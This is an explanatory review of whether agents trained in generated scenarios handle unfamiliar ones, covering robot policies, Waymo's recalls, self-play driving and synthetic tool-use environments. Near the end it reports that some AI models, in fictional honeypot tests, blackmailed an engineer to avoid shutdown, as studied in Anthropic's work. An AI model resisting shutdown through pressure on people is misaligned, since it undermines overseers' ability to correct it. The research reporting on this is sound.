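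The lower scores on the Hunyuan3D-2.1 and Google scenes seem to reflect what the policies had trained on, rather than those scenes being harder. The policy trained on hand-made scenes had not trained with objects from any of the three sources, and it scored between 35% and 39% on all of them. The starting policy also scored about the same on each. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a policy that fails almost two thirds of the time may fail for reasons that have little to do with the objects, so its scores may not reveal differences that matter to a better policy.

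Changing the source also changed the kinds of object, since 48 of the 100 Hunyuan3D-2.1 objects and 18 of the 25 Google scans were of kinds that the generated training scenes didn't contain. The result therefore mixes degree 3 with degree 2, and degree 3 applies only to the objects because the physics stayed the same.

The hand-made scenes look like the easiest case, with a gap of only 4.6 points after 100 training scenes, but there were just three of them. They are modelled on tables from the BridgeV2 recordings that the starting policy had learned from, which probably explains why it did better on them from the start.

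Generated scenes did have an advantage over hand-made ones. Policies trained on three generated scenes reached 50.0% on unseen Hunyuan3D-2.1 objects, compared with 38.4% for the policy trained on three hand-made scenes.

### From the simulator to a real arm

Choi and colleagues tested two policies on a small real arm with one webcam, running ten trials per policy in each of 12 tabletop scenes. The starting policy succeeded in 21.7% of its 120 trials, and a policy trained on all 100 generated scenes succeeded in 75%, a large gain at degree 4. Errors of execution, such as missed grasps and dropped objects, fell from 66.7% of trials to 18.3%. Errors of understanding, such as picking up the wrong object, fell from 18.3% to 6.7%.

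The trained policy did worst, at 50%, on two scenes that went beyond its training. One involved a screwdriver, which had never appeared in its generated scenes, and the other required stacking one unfamiliar teacup on another. The starting policy had scored 0% and 20% on them.

Only these two policies were tested on the real arm, so the experiment doesn't show how much the variety of scenes contributed to the gain there. In simulation, training on one generated scene raised success on unseen scenes from under 10% to over 50%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to grasp reliably, which a single well-made simulated table might teach.

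### New backgrounds, clutter and lighting

A robot that has learned a task on one table may fail when somebody changes the tablecloth. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded-Dreamer*, trained two kinds of policy on 50 human demonstrations for each of seven tasks, including sweeping up rubbish and slicing a sausage. In the familiar setting, the policies succeeded in 54% and 64% of trials on average. With new backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting, they succeeded in 4% and 16%. (The paper's text gives 7.1% for the lower figure, but its results for the seven tasks average 4.3%.)

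Their alternative needs a few photographs and no human demonstrations.

1. Software reconstructs the objects in a physics simulator, where a program carries out the task 100 to 150 times.
2. These runs, with everything but the robot and the objects masked out, train a video model and a second network that infers a robot's actions from a video.
3. An image model makes realistic first frames, with varied backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting.
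4. The video model continues each frame into a video of the robot at work, and the second network extracts the actions.
5. The simulator replays the actions, and the system discards any attempt that fails there.

Policies trained on 50 of these generated attempts per task succeeded in 36% and 49% of trials in the changed settings, slightly below the 43% and 55% achieved with generated data in the familiar setting. When half of the training attempts had failed the simulator check, success in the familiar setting dropped to 21% and 24%. Adding a handful of human demonstrations to the 50 generated attempts improved results to about the level achieved with 50 human demonstrations.

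The test conditions in *Grounded-Dreamer* were real, so this is degree 4, but they varied the same three things that the image model had varied in training. The human demonstrations didn't vary these things. Jiang and colleagues didn't try editing the backgrounds of the demonstrations, which might have given similar protection more simply.

*GeniWorld* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how far one kind of variety in training helps with another. Its world model learned from recordings of a robot at an uncluttered table. Most such models receive the robot's actions as numbers, but this one receives pictures of the robot making the movement and has to predict how the rest of the scene responds. In a simulated benchmark, using pictures made its predictions much more accurate for cluttered tables, which were unlike its training data.

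To produce new training data, an image editor alters the first frame of a scene, for example by replacing a bowl or adding clutter. The system then replays a recorded movement in the altered scene, or a person steers the robot inside the world model, which runs at about eight frames per second.

Gu and colleagues trained policies for four tasks: moving a bowl, folding a towel, placing a mug, and putting a marker in a drawer. Each policy learned from 25 real demonstrations per task. Some also learned from 65 generated demonstrations with objects in new positions, 65 with new looks and objects, or both sets. Each figure in the table comes from 80 trials on a real two-armed robot.

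| Change in the real test | Real data only | With new positions | With new looks and objects | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects placed over a wider area | 37.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Clutter on the table | 33.8% | 38.8% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 30.0% | 42.5% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Different lighting | 30.0% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Generated data helped most with the kind of change it contained. Practice with new positions added 25 points when positions changed but only five when there was clutter, and over 80 trials that five-point gain could easily be chance. Practice with new looks and objects helped more with clutter than with changed positions. The two sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the contrast.

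Performance improved least when the lighting changed. None of the editing instructions that Gu and colleagues show specifies different lighting, although one moves the scene to a café, which would change the lighting incidentally. Lighting is therefore probably the closest of the four changes to one that nobody deliberately generated.

Overall success, which includes the familiar setting, rose from 40.8% to 69.0%. The policy that scored 69.0% trained on about six times as many demonstrations. Without a comparison that used the same number of real demonstrations, it's unclear how much of the gain came from generating the data and how much from having more of it.

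### New objects and layouts

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, controlled for the amount of data in some of their tests. Their system turns a video of a real table into a simulated copy, then makes variants called digital cousins. A variant might have a differently shaped pot, a new arrangement, or another task. A person demonstrates each task 10 to 15 times in simulation, and software generates more demonstrations from these.

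A two-armed robot always trained on 1,000 demonstrations, which either all used the copied object or were divided equally between it and nine variants. In a real task, lifting a pot onto a stove, success with pots absent from training rose from 14% with the copied object alone to 64% with the nine variants added. Variety in the objects evidently helped on this task, but success didn't rise steadily with the number of variants, since it was 38% with one and 16% with three.

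Average success with unfamiliar real objects rose from 22% to 38% across the six combinations of robot and task. The pot task accounts for about half of that gain. The success rate stayed at 4% for a one-armed robot that had to store a marker in a drawer.

The abstract of *SimFoundry* reports average gains of 17, 21 and 40 points from varied objects, layouts and tasks, respectively, and describes all three as real-world results. According to the appendix, the layout and task figures come from simulation. Training on varied layouts raised success in rearranged simulated scenes from 9% to 39%. This result is at degree 1 or 2, depending on how closely the test layouts resembled those in training.

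Such gains may not appear on a real robot, so the best evidence on real layouts is Gu and colleagues' result for objects placed over a wider area. When Ranawaka and colleagues compared existing policies on seven tasks, scores in their simulator had an average correlation of 0.91 with the real ones. But the two-armed robot that had trained only on the copied objects threw away a cup in 97% of simulated trials and in none of the real ones. Training on nine variants raised its real success with the same cup and bin to 28%. Varied objects can apparently also compensate for errors in the copy, much as domain randomisation does.

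The table compares the three studies on their real tests under changed conditions, all at degree 4. For Jiang and colleagues, it gives results for the stronger of the two kinds of policy.

| Study | Real starting material | Generated for training | New in the real test | Trials | Success without and with generated variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | A few photographs | Videos with varied backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting | Backgrounds, tablecloths, lighting | 20 per task, seven tasks | 16% and 49% |
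| Gu and colleagues | 25 demonstrations per task | Videos with varied positions, objects and surroundings | Positions, clutter, objects, lighting | 20 per task and condition | 33% and 66% |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | A video of each scene | Simulated scenes with nine variants of the objects | Objects | 25 per setting | 22% and 38% |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows because the tasks and robots differ. In the first row, only the policy trained without generated variety learned from human demonstrations.

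### New goals

Ranawaka and colleagues also tested whether robots could carry out new instructions. They copied one cluttered table into simulation and had a vision-language model propose 13 tasks, such as putting a baseball in a bowl or a marker on an organiser. They then trained two versions of π0.5, a successor to π0, on all 13 and compared them with a version trained on an existing collection of real robot recordings.

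| | Comparison policy | First trained version | Second trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 practised tasks, real robot | 28% | 45% | 46% |
| 7 new tasks, real robot | 26% | 29% | 26% |

The policies improved by 17 or 18 points on the tasks they had practised and by at most three points on the others. In simulation, one version improved by eight points on the new tasks and the other got four points worse. Practice in generated scenes barely helped here when the goal changed, even though all 13 practised tasks amounted to putting one thing in or on another.

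Practising other tasks does seem to help a robot if it also practises the one it will be tested on. In another simulated experiment, Ranawaka and colleagues replaced some of the demonstrations of throwing away a cup with demonstrations of 13 related tasks, keeping the total number the same. Success at throwing away the cup rose from 8% to 68%. The experiment doesn't test whether a robot can pursue a goal it has never practised.

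### Practice in Genie 3 worlds

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent with a much wider choice of goals. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a Gemini model trained mainly on recordings of people playing games. Its training covered ten environments, seven of them commercial video games. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a player would. Unlike the SIMA agent in the Genie 3 announcement, SIMA 2 also practised in generated worlds.

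Before that practice, the SIMA Team tested the agent in unfamiliar games. The agent beat its predecessor by more than ten points in both Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. These are degree 3 results because another game is in effect another generator, although people built the worlds by hand.

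Gemini's general knowledge probably explains much of the improvement, since the internet has a lot of material about Minecraft. But that knowledge wasn't enough on its own, as Gemini models without the game training succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments. The earlier SIMA agent, which had game training but not Gemini's knowledge, also did badly in new games.

The SIMA Team then let the agent practise without human demonstrations, in the following loop.

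1. Genie 3 generates a photorealistic world.
2. A Gemini model looks at the scene and sets a task that the agent could probably achieve from there.
3. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
4. Gemini watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.
5. The scored attempts become training data for the agent.

The same practice method, without Genie 3, also taught the agent new skills in ASKA. In Genie 3, the agent practised in city scenes and then improved on most tasks in natural scenes that the team had kept out of its practice, so practice can carry over between settings that look very different.

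This is a degree 2 result, because Genie 3 generated both the streets and the countryside. Any quirk in how the model responds to a key press or draws a distant path would appear in both. The tasks mainly involved navigation, which avoids much of the trouble that world models have with physical contact. Walking towards a tree requires far less accurate physics than picking up a branch.

The agent and its judge are both built on Gemini, so they may share blind spots, as may Waymo's Driver and Critic, which are also built on related models. The SIMA Team reduced this risk, but didn't eliminate it, by adjusting the scoring instructions so that scores matched human preferences on a small set of attempts. A harder test would move the agent from Genie 3, where it practiced, to a world made by another generator, and have people or a program judge whether it succeeded.

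### Physics and sudden events

The experiments above varied how things looked, which objects were present and where they lay, but hardly varied how things behaved. Choi and colleagues say their simulator randomised the lighting and the positions of the objects, robot and camera, but they don't list friction or weight. Ranawaka and colleagues randomised surface appearance, camera position and, for one robot, table height, but used a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction.

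The real-world tests involved physical differences from simulation, since no simulated mug behaves exactly like a real one. But the researchers didn't deliberately make a drawer stiffer or a plate more slippery to see when their policies would fail. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they left changes in physical interaction for later work. Robots can be trained for such changes, as OpenAI's robotic hand was, but the newer generators mostly produce other kinds of variety.

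None of the four robot studies reports a test in which somebody moved the target halfway through a trial or knocked the robot's arm, but accidents in Choi and colleagues' real-world trials give a slight indication of what might happen. In one trial, a white eraser slipped from the gripper and landed on a pen. The policy moved the pen out of the way and went back to the eraser, but ran out of time. This suggests that the policy could recover from some mishaps, perhaps because reinforcement learning had let it make mistakes and carry on. In another trial, a piece of broccoli hit the rim of a mug and rolled out of the arm's reach. Many other failures also ended with an object out of reach.

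A policy that imitates generated demonstrations may get less practice at recovering from mistakes. The simulator check in *Grounded-Dreamer* keeps only successful attempts, so the policy sees few mistakes, and only ones from which the robot in the demonstration recovered.

Other quality controls remove unusual cases. Ranawaka and colleagues tell their image model not to generate "weird or unusual" objects, such as a banana with a hole in it, and a second check rejects implausible ones. In Choi and colleagues' scenes, software shrinks any object too large for the gripper, which opens to 74 millimetres. This avoids impossible tasks, but the policy never practised with a mug too wide to grasp, and the real-world tests don't show what it would do with one.

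## What has happened to driverless cars on public roads?

Public roads have the sudden events that the tabletop robot tests left out. Waymo is the largest public example of a company that runs its agent through generated rare events before deploying it where real ones happen. In February 2026, Waymo published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into a real flood in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

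### The car that slowed down

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It owns all of them, so a recall means changing the software or the rules about where the cars may go. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that could be impassable. On the San Antonio road, which had a 40 mph limit, the car detected the water and carried on at reduced speed.

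Labelled pictures can teach a network to recognise floodwater, but to learn how to respond, an agent has to find out what happens to cars that drive into it and to cars that brake hard in fast traffic.

A simple calculation shows how a car could get the first lesson right and the second wrong. Let p be the chance that the water is too deep, L the harm from driving in if it is, and S the cost of stopping. Stopping is the better choice when

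pL > S, or p > S/L.

S is small on a quiet street but larger on a fast road, where it includes the risk that the driver behind doesn't stop in time. If L is 100 and S is 1, the car should stop whenever p is above 1%. If S rises to 20, it should stop only when p is above 20%. A car that estimates p at 10% would therefore stop on the quiet street and carry on cautiously on the fast road. But if the true value of L is 1,000, the threshold on the fast road is only 2%, so carrying on was the wrong choice even though the car's estimate of p was good.

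According to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson described the problem as "specific to higher-speed roadways". That fits this kind of trade-off, though Waymo didn't tell the regulator what caused the problem. Stopping for everything isn't a solution either. Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, had to recall nearly 1,200 cars for braking hard when they shouldn't have, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on why world models for driving get stuck at roadworks. Some of those cases ended in collisions.

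On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes, to make them less likely to meet a flood on a fast road. This interim remedy did not train the cars to deal with water. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

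### Cones, closed lanes and a police roadblock

Waymo's cars had more trouble with freeway roadworks than with floods. In April 2026, six of them drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, five on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. DoNews points out that missing the closure is a perception problem, while noticing it but ranking the dangers wrongly is a planning problem. More practice at spotting cones would help only with the perception problem.

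Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo had changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, so the last three entries came after that update as well. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California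 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates them to 5 November, which would put them before it.)

A day after those three entries, a Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police run a traffic break by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the vehicles behind them, perhaps so that somebody can clear debris ahead. When Hogan first came across one, he had never heard of the practice and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to get past, until an officer blocked its way.

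On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Before it lifts the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports no timetable for this. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

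Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view.

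We can't tell from these counts whether the June update made the cars safer per freeway mile without knowing the freeway mileage before and after. But the update didn't end the problem. We would have to compare the May and October closures to tell whether the cars, like the retrained Go programs, had learned to handle only particular cases.

### A software update that broke a good habit

In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to two features that were each reasonable on their own. Its cars had long been designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release that August changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that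 it was in the way and drove on to clear the path.

Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles that November so that they would prioritize staying stopped for the bus. A year later, the regulator asked whether the update had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre (2026) writes that schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta counted six, and that Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026.

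DoNews describes research by Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University and a team at the University of Michigan, who found that safety training can make a driving model safer in some scenarios and less safe in others. They call this a seesaw effect. A developer who adds thousands of generated floods to the training data should therefore test again how the car responds to school buses.

The table lists the five recalls and what had become of each remedy.

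| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on before a school bus had finished its stop | 3,067 | Software update | Under review by the regulator since 9 November 2026 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Final remedy still in development in May |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, more remote help | On all cars by 29 June, but closed-lane entries recurred |
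| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway rides suspended | No final remedy by 30 November |
| November 2026 | Mishandled an intersection directed by hand | 4,488 | Software update | Finished on 6 November |

All of these failures are at degree 4, which covers real situations of a known type. Engineers have known about floods, cones, school buses and traffic police for as long as they have been building driverless cars, and none of these is as unfamiliar as Boston's molasses flood.

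### 82% fewer injury crashes

Despite the recalls, Waymo's cars have a very good crash record. The company's safety data run through June 2026 and cover 271 million driverless miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a difference of 55 crashes. That works out to about three such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

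This is strong evidence that the cars drive well in ordinary traffic, where most injuries happen. It is weak evidence about any particular rare event, because a car could fail every time that event occurred and still have an excellent average. Suppose a hazard turns up once in every 100 million miles, and a Waymo car has a serious crash every time it meets one. Over 271 million miles, that would add 2.7 crashes to the three, and the cars would still have about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

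The incidents behind the recalls hardly affect the average. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed lanes in the autumn, so those incidents don't add to the crash count, although a car moving at speed among road workers is dangerous. San Antonio isn't one of the five areas in the data. The comparison also suits freeways poorly, because an edition covering miles through December 2025 measured Waymo's cars against human benchmarks for surface streets.

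Restrictions on where and when the cars drive also affect their crash record. If Waymo keeps its cars away from roads that might flood, they will have fewer accidents in floods, whether or not they have learned to stop. This is a good way to protect passengers, but it means the crash rate measures the whole operation, including the people who decide when the cars stay off the road, and not the driving policy alone.

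None of this shows that human drivers handle rare events better. People also drive into floods and pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do the latter before it decided on that recall. A fair comparison would need the human failure rate per encounter with each hazard, which an average over all miles doesn't provide.

### Did the generated floods fail?

It would be easy to conclude that Waymo trained its cars on fake floods and the training didn't work. But Waymo hasn't published which generated scenarios trained the software on the road in April. Its February announcement says that simulating such scenes prepares the Driver for rare events, without tying any scene to a software release. At least four histories would explain a car that detects water and only slows down:

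- The Driver never practised on generated floods, and slowing down was its general response to anything odd on the road.
- It practised on floods in places like the cul-de-sac, where traffic is slow, and the lesson didn't carry over to a 40 mph road.
- It practised on floods at all speeds, but the simulated water did too little harm.
- It practised on accurate floods, and the scoring put too high a price on stopping in fast traffic.

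The remedy for the first two histories is more scenarios, for the third better physics, and for the fourth a change to the Critic but not the generator. The construction-zone failures have just as many possible explanations.

The successes are equally hard to interpret. Generated practice may have helped a Waymo car avoid a wrong-way truck last year, but nobody would have filed a report about it. Without a comparison fleet, the 82% figure can't show whether the method works either. The recalls are therefore inconclusive about the method as a whole, but they do rule out the strongest claim for it, that a company with an excellent generator will have dealt with the hazards on its list before its cars meet them.

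DoNews also argues against blaming the world model for the recalls. It attributes them to familiar hazards combining with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that training didn't cover. This is a plausible guess, but only Waymo can check what the training covered.

### Policies that learned by driving among copies of themselves

Simulated experiments offer cleaner evidence because researchers can control what goes into training. In one kind of experiment, an agent learns by self-play, as KataGo did. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) filled simulated roads with copies of a single policy, which learned by interacting with each other, without any recordings of human drivers. To make the copies drive differently, the researchers varied the vehicles and how much each driver's reward depended on factors such as comfort and avoiding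 collisions. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in all.

The researchers then tested the Gigaflow policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, three benchmarks built by other teams. It beat the best previous results on all three, including on recorded traffic among human drivers, whose behaviour it had never seen. This is an impressive result on a held-out generator test, which is degree 3. In Gigaflow itself, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but that result is degree 1 because the other drivers were copies of the policy.

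Self-play probably carried over so well because the copies created an enormous variety of encounters that nobody had to think of, including merges, standoffs and near-misses. Each copy had to cope with neighbours that were also still learning. But the policy receives the positions of nearby road users and the shape of the road as data, so it never has to recognise anything from camera images. Driving among other cars also never produces a flood, however long it goes on. The result only covers choosing how to act in traffic, which is about half of what the San Antonio car needed.

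Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building Reliable Sim Driving Agents by Scaling Self-Play*, trained agents by self-play on thousands of road scenes from Waymo's public data set. On 10,000 scenes held out from training, the agents reached their goals 99.8% of the time and collided or left the road in less than 0.8% of scenes. This is degree 1, because the test scenes came from the same collection and the other vehicles used the same policy. Each scene lasts only about nine seconds, so a rate of 0.8% would amount to roughly one incident every 20 minutes of driving. That is good enough for the simulated traffic they wanted to build, but far too high for a taxi. On scenes unlike those in training, the agents were only partly robust, although a few minutes of further training brought them close to perfect. This suggests that known gaps can be fixed quickly, but retraining doesn't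 help a car the first time it meets an unfamiliar scene.

### Practising on generated crashes

Closed-loop adversarial training alters recorded drives to try to cause crashes, whereas in self-play crashes happen by chance. In *CAT* (2023), a motion-prediction network generates paths that a nearby vehicle could plausibly have taken, and the program picks one that is fairly likely and would probably hit the agent, given how it currently drives. On drives not used in training, the trained agents were safer in the generated dangerous scenes and in the original recorded traffic.

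The recorded traffic is the more useful test. It falls between degrees 3 and 4, because real people produced the traffic but a simulator computes what happens when the agent departs from the recording. An agent that has practised only against drivers who try to hit it might become too timid to get through ordinary traffic, but the result on recorded drives is some evidence against this.

The simulated attacker's behavior affects how well the agent learns to drive. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024) argued in *SEAL* that many generated attackers are unrealistically aggressive or don't react to the agent. They gave their own attackers skills learned from human driving. Agents trained against these attackers succeeded over 20% more often than agents trained with earlier methods. The advantage held in unaltered recorded scenes, in generated scenes like those in training, and in generated scenes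 unlike them.

Waymo researchers have measured how much a driving agent gains from closed-loop practice, in which it acts and sees the consequences, without any generated crashes. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving to compare pure imitation with imitation plus reinforcement learning. They sorted the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation did well on the easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. On the hardest scenes, adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38%. Some of the benefit that other studies find in generated crashes may therefore come from closed-loop practice, and would appear with recorded scenes too.

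DoNews describes World Engine, a newer system designed to get more out of each real failure. Hongyang Li's team at the University of Hong Kong developed it with Huawei and Tsinghua University. It finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes, and generates variations of the traffic for the policy to practise on. The column applies the same method to a hypothetical car that has driven into roadworks, varying the speeds, cone positions, neighbouring cars and temporary closures. The repaired policy would have to pass all the variants without becoming too cautious elsewhere.

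Nearly all of this research changes how other vehicles move, because vehicle paths are what the recordings contain and the simulators can alter. Waymo's recalls, however, mostly involved water, cones, a school bus's stop arm or an officer's hand signals. An agent may become very good at avoiding a car that swerves into its lane without learning that a gap between two cones isn't a lane.

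## Do language-model agents carry lessons from synthetic scenarios into unfamiliar ones?

Language-model agents work in software, which is much easier to copy than physical conditions such as a flooded road. An agent that orders goods or answers email acts by calling tools, which are functions in other programs. A second language model can write working tools for the agent to practise with. Researchers have tested whether this practice helps an agent use tools it has never seen, and whether it helps the agent behave acceptably when it has a chance to do harm.

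### How a language model writes a practice world

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAPI, a pipeline built at Apple. A Gemini model does nearly all the writing, in six steps.

1. *Invent an app.* People supplied eight categories, such as shopping and finance. The model makes up an app for one of them and lists what a user can do with it.
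2. *Write the software.* The model codes the app's database format and its tools, for example one that searches for products and one that places an order.
3. *Set a task*, such as buying a red mug.
4. *Write a checker*, a short program that inspects the database and reports whether the agent has completed the task.
5. *Fill the database.* The first batch of data contains only what the task needs, here a red mug and a customer's account. Further batches add distractions.
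6. *Solve the task.* The model, which can see the whole database, writes a program that does the job. SynthAPI keeps the task only if the checker reports failure before this program runs and success afterwards.

SynthAPI has 64 apps with 10,472 tools and 458,752 tasks. Ordinary code runs the tools, so ordering a mug changes the database. An agent can therefore be rewarded for a purchase it never made only if the checker is faulty, whereas robots in video world models could be rewarded for grasps that never happened.

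Some checkers are faulty. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar pipeline to write 1,000 environments for about $57 per hundred. They tolerated errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage to save money, and had a language model make the final decision on success, using the checker's findings as evidence.

Other pipelines, such as *SynthTools* (2025), use a language model instead of code to simulate the tools' replies. This makes new tools easy to add, but Szot and colleagues argue that a model has trouble keeping complicated replies consistent over a long task.

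A language model can also invent the users. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the model starts with a made-up person, works out how someone with that background would approach a task, and writes a separate set of tools for that task so that the agent can't rely on memorised ones. The model then cuts the user's request down to something vague, such as a complaint that the checkout service is failing again. SynthAPI has no simulated users, and its tasks are never ambiguous.

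SynthAPI's sixth step also removes every task that its solver can't complete. This makes sense for teaching tool use, but it means the agent never practises on an impossible task, where it should stop and report the problem.

### Results on other people's benchmarks

Szot and colleagues had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempt the tasks and trained smaller Qwen models to imitate its successful attempts. The table gives success rates for a nine-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the share of the original failures that training removed.

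| Test | Degree | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New SynthAPI apps | 1 | 1.5% | 64.0% | 63% |
| AppWorld, harder set | 3 | 26.4% | 77.0% | 69% |
| BFCL, multi-turn tasks | 3 | 39.3% | 53.6% | 24% |
| ASTRA-Bench, hardest setting | 3 | 71.8% | 76.8% | 18% |

Agents improved on all three outside benchmarks, but only the gain on AppWorld was as large as the gain on SynthAPI's own new apps. AppWorld is also the benchmark most like SynthAPI, since both test agents that write code to operate everyday apps. It isn't fully independent, because the researchers used it to choose the mix of training data. ASTRA-Bench isn't either, because two of its developers also worked on SynthAPI. The 24% on BFCL is probably the better guide to how agents perform with tools built by people unconnected to SynthAPI.

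AppWorld does differ from the training data in one way, since some of its tasks combine several apps and every SynthAPI task uses only one. The agents evidently learned something about finding and using tools that they could apply across apps.

Synthetic practice doesn't always help. When Szot and colleagues trained the same model on Nemotron-Agentic, a collection of 335,000 interactions with simulated tools, its AppWorld score fell from 26.4% to 20.8%. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that training in their environments generalises strongly to three benchmarks they didn't use to design those environments. In results that Szot and colleagues quote for models trained there, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 33.5% to 40.8% on BFCL, but an eight-billion-parameter one only improved from 41.3% to 42.3%.

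There is less evidence from real services. *SynthTools* reports gains on several benchmarks, including some with real software interfaces, which would count as degree 4. It concludes that skills learned on synthetic data "may transfer to some real environments".

### More apps or more tasks?

Szot and colleagues trained 849 models to find out what kind of variety matters, which makes theirs the most thorough study of the question for tool-using agents. They varied four quantities: the number of apps A, the number of tasks per app T, the number of different databases for each task S, and the amount of data in each database D. (They chose tasks for variety and ignored the agent's success rate, unlike learnability-based selection.)

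With only 64 to 512 tasks, it was best to take them all from eight apps. From about 4,096 tasks upwards, it was clearly best to spread them over 64. The same thing happened with databases. A small budget went furthest with one database per task, and a large one with four. The formula that summarises these results predicts an agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) · σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν,

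where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first factor is a ceiling, which rises with the variety of apps and databases and with the amount of data. The second describes how closely the agent approaches the ceiling as it practises more tasks per app. A developer who keeps adding tasks to the same apps will therefore see steady progress that levels off too low. In predicting the largest training runs from smaller ones, this formula was off by 0.029 on average, while a formula that used only the total number of tasks was off by 0.171.

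Choi and colleagues' robots also did better on unseen scenes after practising in more scenes. In each study, however, the variety came from one generator. Szot and colleagues' formula does not cover a second generator, and they warn that it may not hold for other pipelines.

### Teaching Claude how to behave

A checker can verify whether an agent bought the mug, but not whether it should have used somebody else's credit card. OpenAI observes in a paper on training models to be beneficial that developers find it harder to train good conduct for every scenario as the uses of AI multiply. Good conduct therefore has to generalise to scenarios that training didn't cover.

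The most detailed public account of an attempt to teach such lessons comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025, its researchers tested models from several companies with honeypots, fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something unethical. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why Claude did this and what would stop it.

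One explanation for Claude 4's bad behavior in unfamiliar situations with tools is that its training didn't cover them. Nearly all of the training Anthropic gave it in good conduct consisted of conversations without tools. In the unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

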